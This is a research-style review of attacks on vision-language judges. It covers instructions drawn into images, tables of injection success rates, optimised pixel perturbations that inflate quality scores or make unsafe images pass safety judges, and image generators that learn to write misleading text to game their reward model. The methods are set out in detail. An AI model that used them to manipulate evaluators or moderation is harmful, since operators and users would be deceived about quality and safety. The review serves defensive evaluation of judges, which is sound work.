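In 2024, many models still read text in images too poorly for such attacks to work often. Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, gave five models 500 pictures, each with a typed task. A white strip above each picture contained an instruction to drop that task and do another one. They counted an attack as successful only if the model responded to the task in the strip alone and did it correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4V switched tasks in 17.0% of cases and responded correctly in 92.9% of those, which gives a success rate of 15.8%. Google's Gemini reached 6.6%, and LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and BLIP-2 stayed below 2%.

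Across the five models, the attack succeeded more often on those that read better, with a correlation of 0.86 between its success rate and accuracy on a separate reading test. But five models are very few, and GPT-4V and Gemini were also better at following instructions, so the correlation can't separate the effects of the two abilities. Reading also doesn't seem to have been the only obstacle, because GPT-4V could read the drawn instructions well but switched tasks more often when it received the same words as typed text. A typed warning to ignore instructions in the image reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-4V to 1.8%.

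*Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, an October 2025 project at ETH Zurich, first tested several models on a single picture of a tiger with commands written in it. The models with up to 32 billion parameters could read the text but did not follow a simple command to say a greeting instead of describing the picture. LLaVA-NeXT-72B, Qwen-VL-Max, GPT-4 and GPT-4o followed it. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o followed a harder command to respond as if the tiger were a cat. Because this test used only one picture, it can't establish a general relationship between a model's size and whether it follows such commands.

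The project's main experiment used text that people would hardly notice. LLaVA-NeXT-72B picked the breed of a cat or dog from four options, and it was right for 91.0% of 500 clean photographs. Each manipulated photograph contained a faint command to give a specific wrong answer. When the lettering could change each colour value by at most about 3% of the full range, the model gave the attacker's answer for 37.6% of the photographs. At a limit of about 13%, it did so for 76.6%. These are the best results over several font sizes and numbers of repetitions, so an attacker with only one attempt would probably do worse.

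The task was question answering, but it is closer to judging than most of the research is. The model had to answer a typed question while the drawn command competed with that question, and the attacker's answer was one of the permitted options. A judge that answers multiple-choice questions about a picture, as in TIFA, is in nearly the same position.

In a 2025 conference paper, Nagaraja and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo, an older commercial model, on everyday photographs with commands written in them. An attack succeeded if the model output the attacker's text instead of describing the photograph. With large, brightly coloured lettering, 12 wordings of the command had success rates between 73% and 100%. They then tried eight of the best wordings at five smaller sizes. Of the 800 attempts at each size, 303 succeeded at the largest, 80 at the middle size and none at the smallest.

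Lowering the contrast, which makes an instruction harder for people to see, also tended to make it less effective on the model. When the researchers blended the letters into the background pixel by pixel, no more than 10% of attempts succeeded. Using a single colour slightly brighter than the background's average raised the success rate to 41%, and also adapting the wording to the objects in the photograph raised it to 64%. Without the difference in brightness, the same adapted wording succeeded only 18% of the time.

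The 64% probably overstates how well the same lettering would work against a judge. GPT-4-turbo received the photographs without any typed text, so it had no instructions other than the drawn command, whereas a judge always has its operator's question or rubric. The sample was also small, at 20 photographs per wording, because the 800 attempts covered eight wordings and included five runs of each image.

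### Reading an instruction without obeying it

Newer models read text in images well enough that an attack's success now depends more on whether the model obeys the command than on whether it can read it. Liu and colleagues tested six of these models on 191 documents, each with a question. They inserted one of three commands into each document: to add a marker after the answer, to put the answer and the marker into a set format, or to replace the answer with a fixed phrase. Each model received the document as typed text in one condition and as page images in another. In both, the system prompt labelled the document as untrusted. The table gives the percentage of replies that carried out the command, first for typed documents and then for page images.

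| Model | Add a marker | Change the format | Replace the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8 → 5.0 | 71.7 → 11.4 | 98.7 → 78.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0 → 0.0 | 72.1 → 0.0 | 29.5 → 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.5 → 0.0 | 5.1 → 0.0 | 0.9 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0 → 47.3 | 97.9 → 59.8 | 30.6 → 0.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1 → 4.5 | 61.6 → 1.9 | 0.2 → 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9 → 0.6 | 89.3 → 6.7 | 3.6 → 0.0 |

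Replacing the answer is the closest of the three to an attack on a judge, because a party that wants a higher score needs to change the answer. Adding a marker after an honest score doesn't raise it. By this measure, Gemini was far more resistant than it appears in the first two columns, and only Qwen3-VL-8B was easy to steer through an image. Qwen3-VL-8B is also the official judge of GenEval2. A judge sees a picture and a short question instead of a long document, so the 78% doesn't carry over directly, but it's a good reason to test that benchmark's judge with injected instructions.

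Liu and colleagues tested whether the other models had failed to read the commands by asking three of them to copy out the inserted passage. GPT-5-nano copied 52% of the drawn commands to add a marker and 54% of those to change the format, but carried out none of either. Gemini copied more than 90% of both kinds and carried out 38% of the marker commands and 58% of the format commands. With Qwen, the researchers also replaced the page images with OCR transcripts, including any misread characters. Qwen carried out 42% of the marker and format commands in the transcripts, compared with 1% in the images. The OCR software had extracted enough of the words for the commands to work, so poor legibility can't explain most of the failures.

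A model may carry out the command during the copying test instead of copying it, as Qwen did in 89 of 90 cases when it received the replacement command as typed text. A low copying score therefore doesn't prove that a model couldn't read the words. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) distinguishes reading an instruction from obeying it by recording separately whether a web agent states the hidden instruction and whether it performs the attacker's action on the page.

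*Render Before Reading* attributes the difference between typed and drawn commands to training. Models learn to follow instructions mostly from typed examples, while images usually appear in training as things to describe. The paper compares four open models before and after instruction training. For Qwen3.5-9B, this training raised the success rate of typed injections from 2.4% to 69.0%, but that of drawn ones only from 0% to 4.8%.

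They then trained three other open models on harmless instructions drawn as images. Although the training data contained no attacks, the success rate of injections drawn as images rose by 13 to 19 points. A developer who teaches a model to work from screenshots or scanned forms could unintentionally weaken a judge that uses the same model.

Whether a model obeys an instruction in an image also depends on what the operator types. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the page the same and changed whether the user's message prohibited or permitted the instruction on it. Gemini carried out few of the drawn marker and format commands when the message prohibited them, and all of them when it permitted them. Some legitimate rubrics may come close to giving such permission. For example, a judge that marks worksheets might need to follow the printed instructions to work out what a correct answer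 looks like.

An attacker can make a command more effective by tailoring it to the user's question. Qwen carried out replacement commands 18 to 30 points more often when they repeated the question than when they were generic. Public benchmarks publish their questions, so anyone whose images they score can do this. Repeated attempts also help. In a test where each command had its own page, Qwen added the marker 37 points less often for drawn commands than for typed ones when the attacker had one attempt, but only 3 points less often when the attacker could try eight different wordings. GPT-5-nano remained much harder to steer through images even after eight attempts. A single test can therefore understate the risk to some judges from an evaluated party that can submit repeatedly and see its scores.

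Liu and colleagues also examined where Qwen holds a command by preventing the rest of the sequence from drawing on the tokens at the command's position. For typed commands, success fell to zero, from 91% for adding a marker and 83% for changing the format. For drawn commands, it fell only from 53% to 47% and from 79% to 76%, respectively, and it reached zero when they blocked the entire page. The vision encoder had already spread the command across the page's other visual tokens. To stop the model from using the words, an operator would thus have to remove them from the pixels before the encoder processes the image.

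### A reply that still counts as a verdict

A judge that follows the injected instruction doesn't help the attacker if the operator's software can't find a score in its reply. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) uses a prompt that asks the judge to analyze the picture and then give a line in the exact form "Score: X". Most of the experiments above would count a reply consisting only of the attacker's phrase as a success, but that reply contains no such line. Depending on the operator's rules, the software might repeat the query, leave the result blank or flag the submission.

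A score is an easy target in one respect, because a rating such as 9 leaves little room for copying errors. When Liu and colleagues told Qwen to output long random strings, many of the failures came from miscopied characters, not from ignoring the instruction.

How much an attacker gains from an instruction depends on the judging protocol. If the judge writes a rating, one successful command can set the whole score. If the operator uses the probability of "Yes" as the score, every image produces a valid score, but a command to write a certain number may hardly affect the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits. If the operator asks many small questions in separate queries, the command has to work each time. A command that works on one query in five would change at most a fifth of the answers on average. The attacker would gain less from each image but would also be less likely to gain nothing.

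### Which results come from judges

Few of these experiments tested judges. Kimura and colleagues used general tasks about pictures, Nagaraja and colleagues effectively tested captioning, and both the ETH Zurich project and Liu and colleagues tested question answering. Hwang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used real judging protocols, but their overlays contained no commands to the judge. FRAME's overlaid text is often phrased as a command, such as a request to create a certain image, but the command is meant for the image generator.

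Shalankin's study of street photographs directly tests written instructions, because the pictures in its main experiments contained a command to give a particular rating. A plain score label moved the ratings further than this command did, as one would expect of models that read well but obey less reliably. For judges of this size, a false label may be more dangerous than an instruction, though larger judges may differ.

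The evidence for judges of written text is older and more direct. *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot, 2025) reported a success rate above 30% for injections aimed at the judge's final decision, and some success for those aimed at its stated reasoning. Al Masoud and colleagues describe JudgeDeceiver, which computes the injected text instead of relying on a handwritten command. The text is optimised to make the judge choose the attacker's answer, to work wherever that answer appears in the list, and to read naturally enough to avoid detection.

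Such optimised text is much less effective when shown as an image. *Render Before Reading* used reinforcement learning to find short endings that made an injected instruction more effective. On the study's document tasks, these attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini 86.7% of the time as typed text but never as images. Against Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the rate fell from 92.9% as text to 14.3% as images, but rose to 56.1% when the researchers optimised the endings for images from the start. Results from text judges are therefore a poor guide to how an image judge would respond to the same words.

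No one seems to have published a direct test of injected instructions on judges of video, speech or rendered web pages, although related work may exist under other names. For web pages, the closest work is *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to guard a web agent. The guard receives the user's typed instruction and a screenshot, decides whether any text in the screenshot is meant to divert the agent, and identifies that text. This is a judging task, but a direct test would put text on the page that tells the guard which verdict to return, rather than text meant to divert the agent.

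For speech, the closest evidence comes from *Render Before Reading*, which converted documents containing injected instructions into audio. With GPT-Audio-Mini, 27.3% of the attacks succeeded as typed text and 1.3% as speech. With Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, 50.5% succeeded as text and 15.8% as speech. Both models still answered most questions about the documents correctly, so they had evidently understood the speech. A judge of spoken answers might also follow injected instructions less often, but these models were deciding whether to call a software tool, not what mark to give. If a video judge looks at only a sample of frames, the instruction would have to appear in one of them.

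### How often recent models obey

*Render Before Reading*, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Leiden University, gives independent results for ten recent models on two tests. In DirectInject, a model answers questions about an article, code, a CV or an email that contains an instruction to call an unrelated tool, for example to transfer money. The attack succeeds if the model makes the call. In AgentDojo, an agent carries out tasks in banking, travel and office software, and the instruction arrives in the output of a tool. This attack succeeds only if the agent completes the attacker's action exactly. Each cell gives the attack success rate in percent, first for typed text and then for plain black lettering in an image.

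| Model | DirectInject | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 → 0.0 | 1.5 → 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.8 → 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0 → 0.0 | 29.2 → 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3 → 0.0 | 14.6 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2 → 55.4 | 83.1 → 41.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0 → 46.4 | 90.0 → 49.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 → 64.3 | 32.3 → 23.8 |
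| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4 → 58.9 | 60.8 → 22.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4 → 7.1 | 50.8 → 12.3 |

The developers of several of these models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have since released newer flagships that the study doesn't cover. General ability doesn't predict resistance among the ten models tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed instructions drawn in the image in more than half of the DirectInject cases, while the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano followed none. The difference probably comes from how each developer trains its models to treat untrusted content. An operator's choice of model could therefore greatly affect how vulnerable the judge is, even between models that grade equally well.

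These rates could be higher or lower for judging. An unexpected request to transfer money looks suspicious, and a model may have learned to refuse it. But a judge is already expected to give a score, so a model that refuses the transfer might still raise the score when asked. On the other hand, Liu and colleagues found that in five of their six models, an instruction in an image almost never replaced the answer to the user's question.

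The zeros in the table also come from tests with seven fixed wordings. For a set of banking tasks in AgentDojo, the researchers collected attacks from two automated search methods and from seven human experts, who spent 144 hours writing them. They tried every attack on six models. At least one attack in image form succeeded on 11.9% of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, 16.7% with GPT-5.5 and 97.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

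## Pixel changes optimised to raise the score

In an adversarial perturbation, the attacker computes pixel changes that raise the judge's score directly, so the attack needs no legible words. An injected instruction works only if the judge reads and follows it, and a person who opens the file may be able to read it too.

### What a budget of 8/255 allows

Finding these changes is a constrained optimisation problem. With $v$, $t$ and $J$ again standing for the image, the text it should match and the judge, the attacker looks for

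$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(v + \delta,\, t)$$

In RobustMLLMJudge, Wang and colleagues set the budget $\epsilon$, the limit on each pixel value's change, at 8/255. An ordinary image file stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, so this budget lets each number rise or fall by up to 8, about 3% of the full range. For example, a pixel stored as (120, 130, 140) can become anything between (112, 122, 132) and (128, 138, 148).

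Such small changes can move a score a long way because there are so many of them. For small changes, the new score is roughly

$$J(v+\delta) \approx J(v) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

where $g_i$, the gradient, states how fast the score rises as pixel value $i$ increases. If every change goes in the direction that helps, all the terms add up. Random changes mostly cancel out. An image of 896 by 896 pixels has about 2.4 million values, and if they all mattered equally, changes in the helpful direction would have about 1,500 times the effect of random ones. The approximation fails for larger changes, so the real advantage is smaller, but it is still considerable. Random speckle lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's average VQAScore by 0.5 points, while the best optimised attack in the study raised it by 35.6.

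Text gives an attacker less room for this kind of search, because a token can only be replaced with another token, not adjusted slightly. *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) found that adding random noise to an image changed a model's output probabilities more than replacing words in the prompt with synonyms did. The comparison is rough, since there is no obvious way to say how much noise is equivalent to one synonym.

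The budget limits how much the pixels can change, but changes within it may still be visible. Wang and colleagues describe their RobustMLLMJudge perturbations as imperceptible but report no test with human viewers. Yao, Zhu and Zhang (2026) write in *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* that existing attacks often either leave visible traces or transfer poorly to models that the attacker can't inspect.

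### Why aiming at the number works poorly

An attacker with the judge's weights could adjust the pixels until the model writes the top score, such as "100.0", but Wang and colleagues give two reasons why this generalises badly. The resulting pattern fits the wording and scale of one protocol, and another protocol may never ask for a number. A number such as "100.0" can also take several tokens, which divides the optimisation between raising the probability of each one, whereas "Yes" is a single token.

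On LLaVA-1.5-7B, optimising the pixels for a top score raised the average written rating by 0.6 points under VIEScore and 2.7 under T2I-CompBench++, but lowered VQAScore by 1.6. Optimising for the answer "Yes" raised VQAScore by 36.5 points and the Davidsonian Scene Graph score by 10.6. It also raised the T2I-CompBench++ rating by 3.6 points, even though that judge never answers "Yes". The top-score target did better only under VIEScore, by 0.2 points.

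This mainly hinders an attacker who wants one image to succeed under several protocols. A developer competing on a single public benchmark knows the exact question and may be satisfied with a pattern that works only there.

### The two parts of MGSIA

Wang and colleagues call their own attack MGSIA, for Manifold-Guided Semantic Induction Attack. It looks for the change $\delta$, within the budget, that makes this quantity as small as possible:

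$$L(\delta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log P(\text{"Yes"} \mid v+\delta,\, q)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[\|h(v+\delta,\, p) - \mu_p\|_2^2\big]$$

The first term averages over many small questions $q$ about the content the attacker wants the judge to see, such as whether the boats are green when the generator drew grey ones. It shrinks as the model's probability of answering "Yes" to each question rises. A language model writes these questions using the Davidsonian Scene Graph method, and Wang and colleagues add one VQAScore-style question about the whole image.

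In the second term, $h$ is the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, just before it starts to output a score under some protocol $p$. Wang and colleagues recorded this state for unaltered images that scored very highly and averaged the recorded states to get a centre $\mu_p$. The term measures how far the manipulated image's state lies from that centre, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. The term is included because an image might get "Yes" on each small question while the model's state remains unlike the state a good image produces, and the image could then still score poorly under a protocol with different questions.

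For an unsafe image, the attack pushes the model to answer "Yes" to questions about a harmless scene that isn't in the picture, without mentioning safety. When the researchers instead optimised for "Yes" to a direct question about whether the image was safe, the safety score fell instead of rising under three of five protocols, in one case by 40 points. When they optimised an image to make the model generate a sentence declaring it free of harmful content, the score fell under all five, to zero under one. Drawing the same sentence on the image had also lowered most safety scores, so the effect doesn't depend on legible lettering.

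How much each part contributes depends on the task. On unsafe images from the HADES collection, the questions alone raised five safety scores by 11 to 39 points, the internal-state term alone by 15 to 46, and the two together by 17 to 55. On the quality images with LLaVA, the internal-state term added at most 0.4 points under any protocol and slightly reduced VQAScore.

### Effects by protocol

The table gives average scores out of 100 before and after MGSIA when the attacker has white-box access to the judge. The first six rows are scores for image quality, and the last five are scores for safety on the HADES images, where a higher score means the judge rates the image as safer.

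| Protocol | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 63.0 → 98.6 | 75.4 → 89.0 |
| Davidsonian Scene Graph | 87.4 → 98.1 | 82.4 → 96.6 |
| TIFA | 84.8 → 94.0 | 87.8 → 96.6 |
| VIEScore | 89.2 → 89.9 | 82.0 → 93.2 |
| T2I-CompBench++ | 84.3 → 88.3 | 83.4 → 94.6 |
| FRAME's rating prompt | 84.8 → 88.3 | 81.0 → 94.0 |
| Safety: several yes-or-no questions combined | 40.1 → 64.8 | 32.1 → 60.2 |
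| Safety: one question about harmful content | 62.3 → 83.4 | 46.5 → 86.2 |
| Safety: CLUE, many small questions about rules | 59.6 → 60.6 | 81.8 → 98.7 |
| Safety: short rating prompt | 78.1 → 80.3 | 27.9 → 83.3 |
| Safety: detailed policy prompt | 71.3 → 77.2 | 11.2 → 54.9 |

The largest quality gain, under VQAScore, is the least surprising, because MGSIA optimises the answer to nearly the same question on the same model. The attack also includes the questions from Davidsonian Scene Graph. TIFA and the three written ratings are better evidence that the pattern transfers to questions it wasn't built for. Qwen's written ratings rose by 11 to 13 points, compared with about half a point under the text overlay.

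LLaVA's written ratings barely changed, but that is weak evidence of robustness. Blurring an image should lower its quality rating. It lowered Qwen's ratings by 7 to 12 points under the three rating prompts, but LLaVA's by less than one. LLaVA apparently gives most images a similar rating whatever is done to them, which makes its ratings hard to inflate but also not very useful.

The single-question safety protocol asks whether the image contains harmful content, so a "Yes" lowers the safety score. MGSIA raised this score by 40 points on Qwen, and by 17 with the first term alone, whereas only making the model more inclined to say "Yes" should have lowered it. The perturbation therefore seems to change what the model represents as being in the picture.

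The attacker also doesn't need high-scoring examples from the collection under test. MGSIA raised the average score of unsafe images from T2I-RiskyPrompt under the short rating prompt from 9.5 to 81.9 with example images from HADES, and to 73.9 with examples from T2I-RiskyPrompt itself. These averages don't show how many unsafe images would pass a moderation system, which depends on the threshold its operator sets.

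Other optimised attacks raised scores much less. Several existing methods alter an image so that it resembles a target image in the model's internal representation. An attacker whose generator failed to draw the requested scene has no such target, or it would submit that image instead. Wang and colleagues therefore used the submitted image with the requested text written on it as the target. Most of the resulting quality gains were below one point.

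On Qwen, MGSIA's scores stopped rising once the limit on pixel changes exceeded about 12/255, and the scores of the strongest rival attacks fell, perhaps because the judge penalised the visible damage.

Wang and colleagues also tried removing the perturbation before judging. With Qwen and VQAScore, the average score was 75.4 for clean images and 89.0 for manipulated ones. JPEG compression lowered the manipulated average only to 87.1, while random cropping lowered it to 79.9 and a generative model that removes noise lowered it to 79.3. When the attacker prepared for the defence, the average was 87.8 with cropping and 91.5 with JPEG compression, which was higher than the 89.0 with no defence. Wang and colleagues report no such attack against the noise-removing model.

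### Transfer to other judges

In the results so far, the attacker had the weights of the model that gave the score. To test how much of the effect carries over to other models, Wang and colleagues computed perturbations on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and submitted the altered images to a larger Qwen model and to GPT-5. The table shows the change in average rating and, where they report it, the change caused by random speckle.

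| Judge | Change to the image | VIEScore | T2I-CompBench++ | FRAME's rating prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MGSIA | +11.19 | +11.21 | +12.98 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Speckle | +0.64 | −0.24 | +0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | MGSIA | +4.65 | +6.07 | +3.62 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Speckle | +0.21 | +0.27 | +0.78 |
| GPT-5 | MGSIA | +0.22 | +0.70 | +0.02 |

A pattern optimised on a small model also raises scores from a larger model in the same family, though by less. The larger Qwen's VQAScore rose by 11.4 points, compared with 13.6 on the smaller model. In the LLaVA family the gain shrank more, from 35.6 points on the 7-billion-parameter model to 13.4 on the 13-billion one. Related models probably share enough of their vision encoder or training for one pattern to affect both. An operator who publishes a small model and judges with a larger one from the same family therefore gives attackers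 a usable stand-in for the judge.

Specialised training did not make judges safer when they were derived from the models used to compute the attack. Perturbations computed on LLaVA-1.5 raised the average safety score of PerspectiveVision, a safety classifier built from LLaVA, by 34.1 points, from 26.5 to 60.7. Those computed on Qwen2.5-VL raised the score from LLaVA-Reward, a scoring model that Wang and colleagues say was trained from Qwen2.5-VL, by 26.9 points. They present these gains as evidence of a flaw that specialised training doesn't remove. The gains support that claim, but both evaluators were derived from models the attacker had access to. The third evaluator, the CLIP-FlanT5 model built for VQAScore, has a different language model, and its score rose by 6.9 points.

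The claim about commercial models is much weaker. Wang and colleagues describe the transfer to GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash as robust and conclude that attackers can compromise commercial judges without knowing their weights. Yet the gains on GPT-5 were between 0.02 and 0.70 points out of 100, and meaningless speckle moved the two Qwen judges by up to 0.80 under the same prompts. The study reports no speckle result for GPT-5, no repeated runs and no error bars. Suppose that GPT-5 rated all 750 images and that the change for a single image typically varied by 10 points either way. The average change would then have a standard error of

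$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{750}} \approx 0.37$$

so even the largest gain would lie less than two standard errors from zero. The missing error bars hardly matter for a rise of 35 points, but here they decide the question.

One argument for a real effect is that Wang and colleagues report a positive change under all three protocols on both commercial models. Six positive results would happen by chance only once in 64 times. But that calculation assumes the six tests are independent, and they all used the same kind of manipulated images. At best, the results suggest a real effect that is too small to matter except when comparing generators that are almost tied.

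### Disturbing a reply and choosing it

Pixel noise can make a judge give the wrong score without helping the attacker. Much of the literature on vision-language models blurs the distinction between causing an error and helping the attacker, but Liu and Lao (2026) measured the two separately in *VisInject*. For each of seven target phrases, including a web address and an advertising line, they computed an abstract image that pushed small open models towards that phrase whatever question the user asked. A second network turned each abstract image into faint noise, within a budget of 16/255, which they added to seven ordinary photographs and screenshots. They then asked the models the same questions about the clean and altered versions, producing 6,615 pairs of replies.

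The replies changed in 66.4% of pairs by a simple measure of text similarity. A language model that compared the replies in each pair found a substantial change of content in 46.6% of them. In only 50 pairs (0.76%), the reply to the altered image contained something related to the target phrase that the clean reply lacked, and in 31 of those it was a vague fragment on the same theme. The exact phrase appeared twice, apparently in reply to the same question about the same screenshot of code. One of the seven target phrases told the model to disregard its earlier instructions, and none of its 945 pairs contained any trace of it.

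BLIP-2 accounts for a third of the data and distorts the totals, because it gave the same reply to the clean and altered image in all 2,205 of its pairs. Without it, nearly every reply changed and about 1.1% contained target-related content, which widens the gap between the two measures. Liu and Lao suggest that BLIP-2 compresses images too heavily for the noise to survive, or that their second network filtered out the part of the signal that would have affected BLIP-2. They didn't run the experiment that could separate these explanations. The injection counts also depend on one language model's labels, which the researchers checked against another language model but not against people.

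Noise that makes a judge's ratings random may help a bad submission, though it would hurt a good one. If it replaced a rating of 1 on a five-point scale with a random rating, the average result would be 3. In RobustMLLMJudge, however, random speckle left most average scores almost unchanged. To raise its average score over hundreds of benchmark images, an evaluated party needs pixel changes that consistently raise the ratings.

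The low injection rate in VisInject doesn't mean that pixels can't control a reply. Liu and Lao blame much of it on the second network, which tends to keep the general topic of a phrase and lose the wording. For example, one model described a shipping bill as containing an account number when the target phrase had mentioned a card number. An attacker who holds the weights can avoid this loss by optimising each photograph directly, as Wang, Wang and colleagues do with their attack, VMA. It maximises the probability of a complete reply $y_1, \ldots, y_l$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

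$$P(y_1, \ldots, y_l \mid x, c) = \prod_{i=1}^{l} P(y_i \mid x, c, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the altered image and $c$ is the typed prompt. Long replies are hard to control because the token probabilities multiply. If each of ten tokens has a probability of 95%, the whole reply has a probability of 60%. Even so, VMA made four open models produce an arbitrarily chosen sentence in about 90% of attempts, with rates from 78% to 100% across combinations of model and prompt.

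A verdict is far shorter than those sentences, so a white-box attacker who knows the judge's prompt should be able to make the judge output one more easily. The poor results from aiming at "100.0" don't contradict this, because VMA optimises for one model and one prompt and doesn't have to satisfy several protocols. Neither paper tests VMA on a judge.

Commercial models are harder to attack because the attacker has to compute the pattern on other models. In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models, all of which now have newer successors. They had considerable success with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5 but very little with Claude-4.5. They combined a faint rendering of the target words with an optimised perturbation and kept the total change within 16/255, twice the limit used in MGSIA.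 They computed both on openly available image encoders related to CLIP, so that those encoders would represent the photograph similarly to a picture of the target words.

In one task, the models answered science questions about images, and the attacker wanted the reply "None of the above". In the other, the models described photographs, and the attacker wanted a specific sentence. The table gives the attack success rate on 100 images per task, with the average similarity between the reply and the target in brackets.

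| Model | Answering questions | Describing photographs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% (0.82) | 74% (0.34) |
| GPT-5 | 58% (0.58) | 53% (0.25) |
| Gemini-2.5 | 79% (0.79) | 81% (0.35) |
| Claude-4.5 | 2% (0.02) | 7% (0.03) |

An attack counted as successful if a language model rated the similarity above 0.3 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In the question task, the average similarity almost equalled the success rate, so the successful replies matched the target nearly perfectly. In the description task, the successes averaged less than 0.5, so many of them only resembled the sentence. A repeat of the description task with 1,000 images gave success rates of 65% for GPT-4o, 54% for GPT-5 and 73% for Gemini-2.5.

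It was easier to make a model give an exact reply when that reply was short and already plausible, as a judge's "Yes" or "9" is, than when it was a sentence unrelated to the picture. Older attacks show a similar pattern. Ding and colleagues note that two earlier methods succeeded more than 90% of the time at making commercial models describe a different natural image. When they gave these methods the target sentence instead, the success rates on GPT-4o fell to 32% and 42%.

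Given these results, MGSIA's tiny gains do not show that GPT-5 would be a secure judge. Ding and colleagues' attack controlled GPT-5's replies in more than half of the cases. They had twice the budget, used several encoders instead of one complete model, and added faint lettering, without which the success rate on GPT-4o's descriptions fell from 74% to 54%. Any of these differences could explain the result. But the models were not given a rubric or asked for a score. Whether the method would inflate a commercial judge's scores is an open question that a modest experiment could answer.

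Claude-4.5 resisted almost every attempt, and the experiments don't show why. Such resistance may not last as attacks improve. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) raised one older method's success rate on Claude-4.0 from 8% to 30% by making the optimisation steadier. Researchers also can't yet predict which models a given pattern will affect. *Understanding and Enhancing Encoder-based Adversarial Transferability against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes transfer between architectures as poorly understood for attacks that, like this one, optimise against the vision encoder alone. Operators therefore have to test a particular judge to find out whether it is vulnerable.

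## Image generators that learn to write text for their judge

In the attacks described so far, a person chose the caption, the command or the target of the pixel changes. When a developer trains an image generator on a judge's scores, usually just to get better pictures, the generator can learn similar manipulations without anyone intending an attack.

### How training on a score works

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called DDPO. It applies to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until an image $x_0$ remains. The aim is to maximise the average score over a set of prompts $c$:

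$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0, c)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights and $r$ for the judge's score. The algorithm generates a batch of images, obtains a score for each, and moves the weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x_0, c)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\right]$$

Each term in the sum is the adjustment that would make one denoising step more likely. Multiplying each term by the image's score gives more weight to the steps that led to high-scoring images. DDPO also subtracts the average score for the same prompt, so images that score below that average become less likely.

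Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prompt is "six turtles" and the generator draws four pictures, each with eight turtles. The judge gives three of them 0.70. The fourth has marks in the sky that look a little like the word "six", and the judge gives it 0.74. Training compares each score with the average, 0.71, regardless of why the score was high or low, so it makes the fourth picture more likely and the other three less likely. The next batch will probably contain more marks of that kind, and the most legible ones will score best.

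DDPO uses only the judge's scores, so its access is black-box. But it collects 256 scored images per round of training and tens of thousands per run, far more feedback than most outside attackers could get. Other methods also use the judge's gradients, passing them back through the image to the generator's weights. This is close to the white-box perturbation attack, but it changes the generator and so affects every later image. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) therefore treats the resulting errors as a form of adversarial attack.

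These errors are usually called reward hacking. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as a rise in scores while people judge the images to be worse or to contain undesirable patterns.

### Turtles with a caption

Black and colleagues wanted Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate images that better matched their prompts, without paying people to rate them. They had an early version of LLaVA describe each image, and the reward was the similarity between the description and the prompt, as measured by BERTScore.

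The method worked on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", which the original generator had never drawn correctly. During training, the pictures came to show the requested animals and activities much more faithfully. They also became more cartoonish, although nobody had asked for that. Black and colleagues suggest that the generator's original training data may have shown such scenes mostly as illustrations, or that LLaVA may recognise simple drawings more easily.

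When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write text resembling the number instead of drawing the right count. In the published example, the words "sixx ttutttas" appear above eight turtles. LLaVA interpreted the lettering as the number in the prompt, so its description matched the prompt and the reward rose. Black and colleagues identified this as a typographic attack, which was already known to work on CLIP.

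A person trying to mislead LLaVA would have spelled "six turtles" correctly. Stable Diffusion 1.4 could not spell reliably, but a rough approximation was evidently enough for LLaVA. The generator may have learned to imitate a few letters because that was easier than drawing the right number of animals.

Black and colleagues also had trouble with a counting prompt in a separate experiment in the same paper. They trained a generator on ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences, and checked the images with a second model that predicts aesthetic ratings. For "four wolves in the park", one of four prompts, the second model's rating began to fall within 25,000 scored images. They describe this decline as neither severe nor unusually fast and don't attribute it to lettering.

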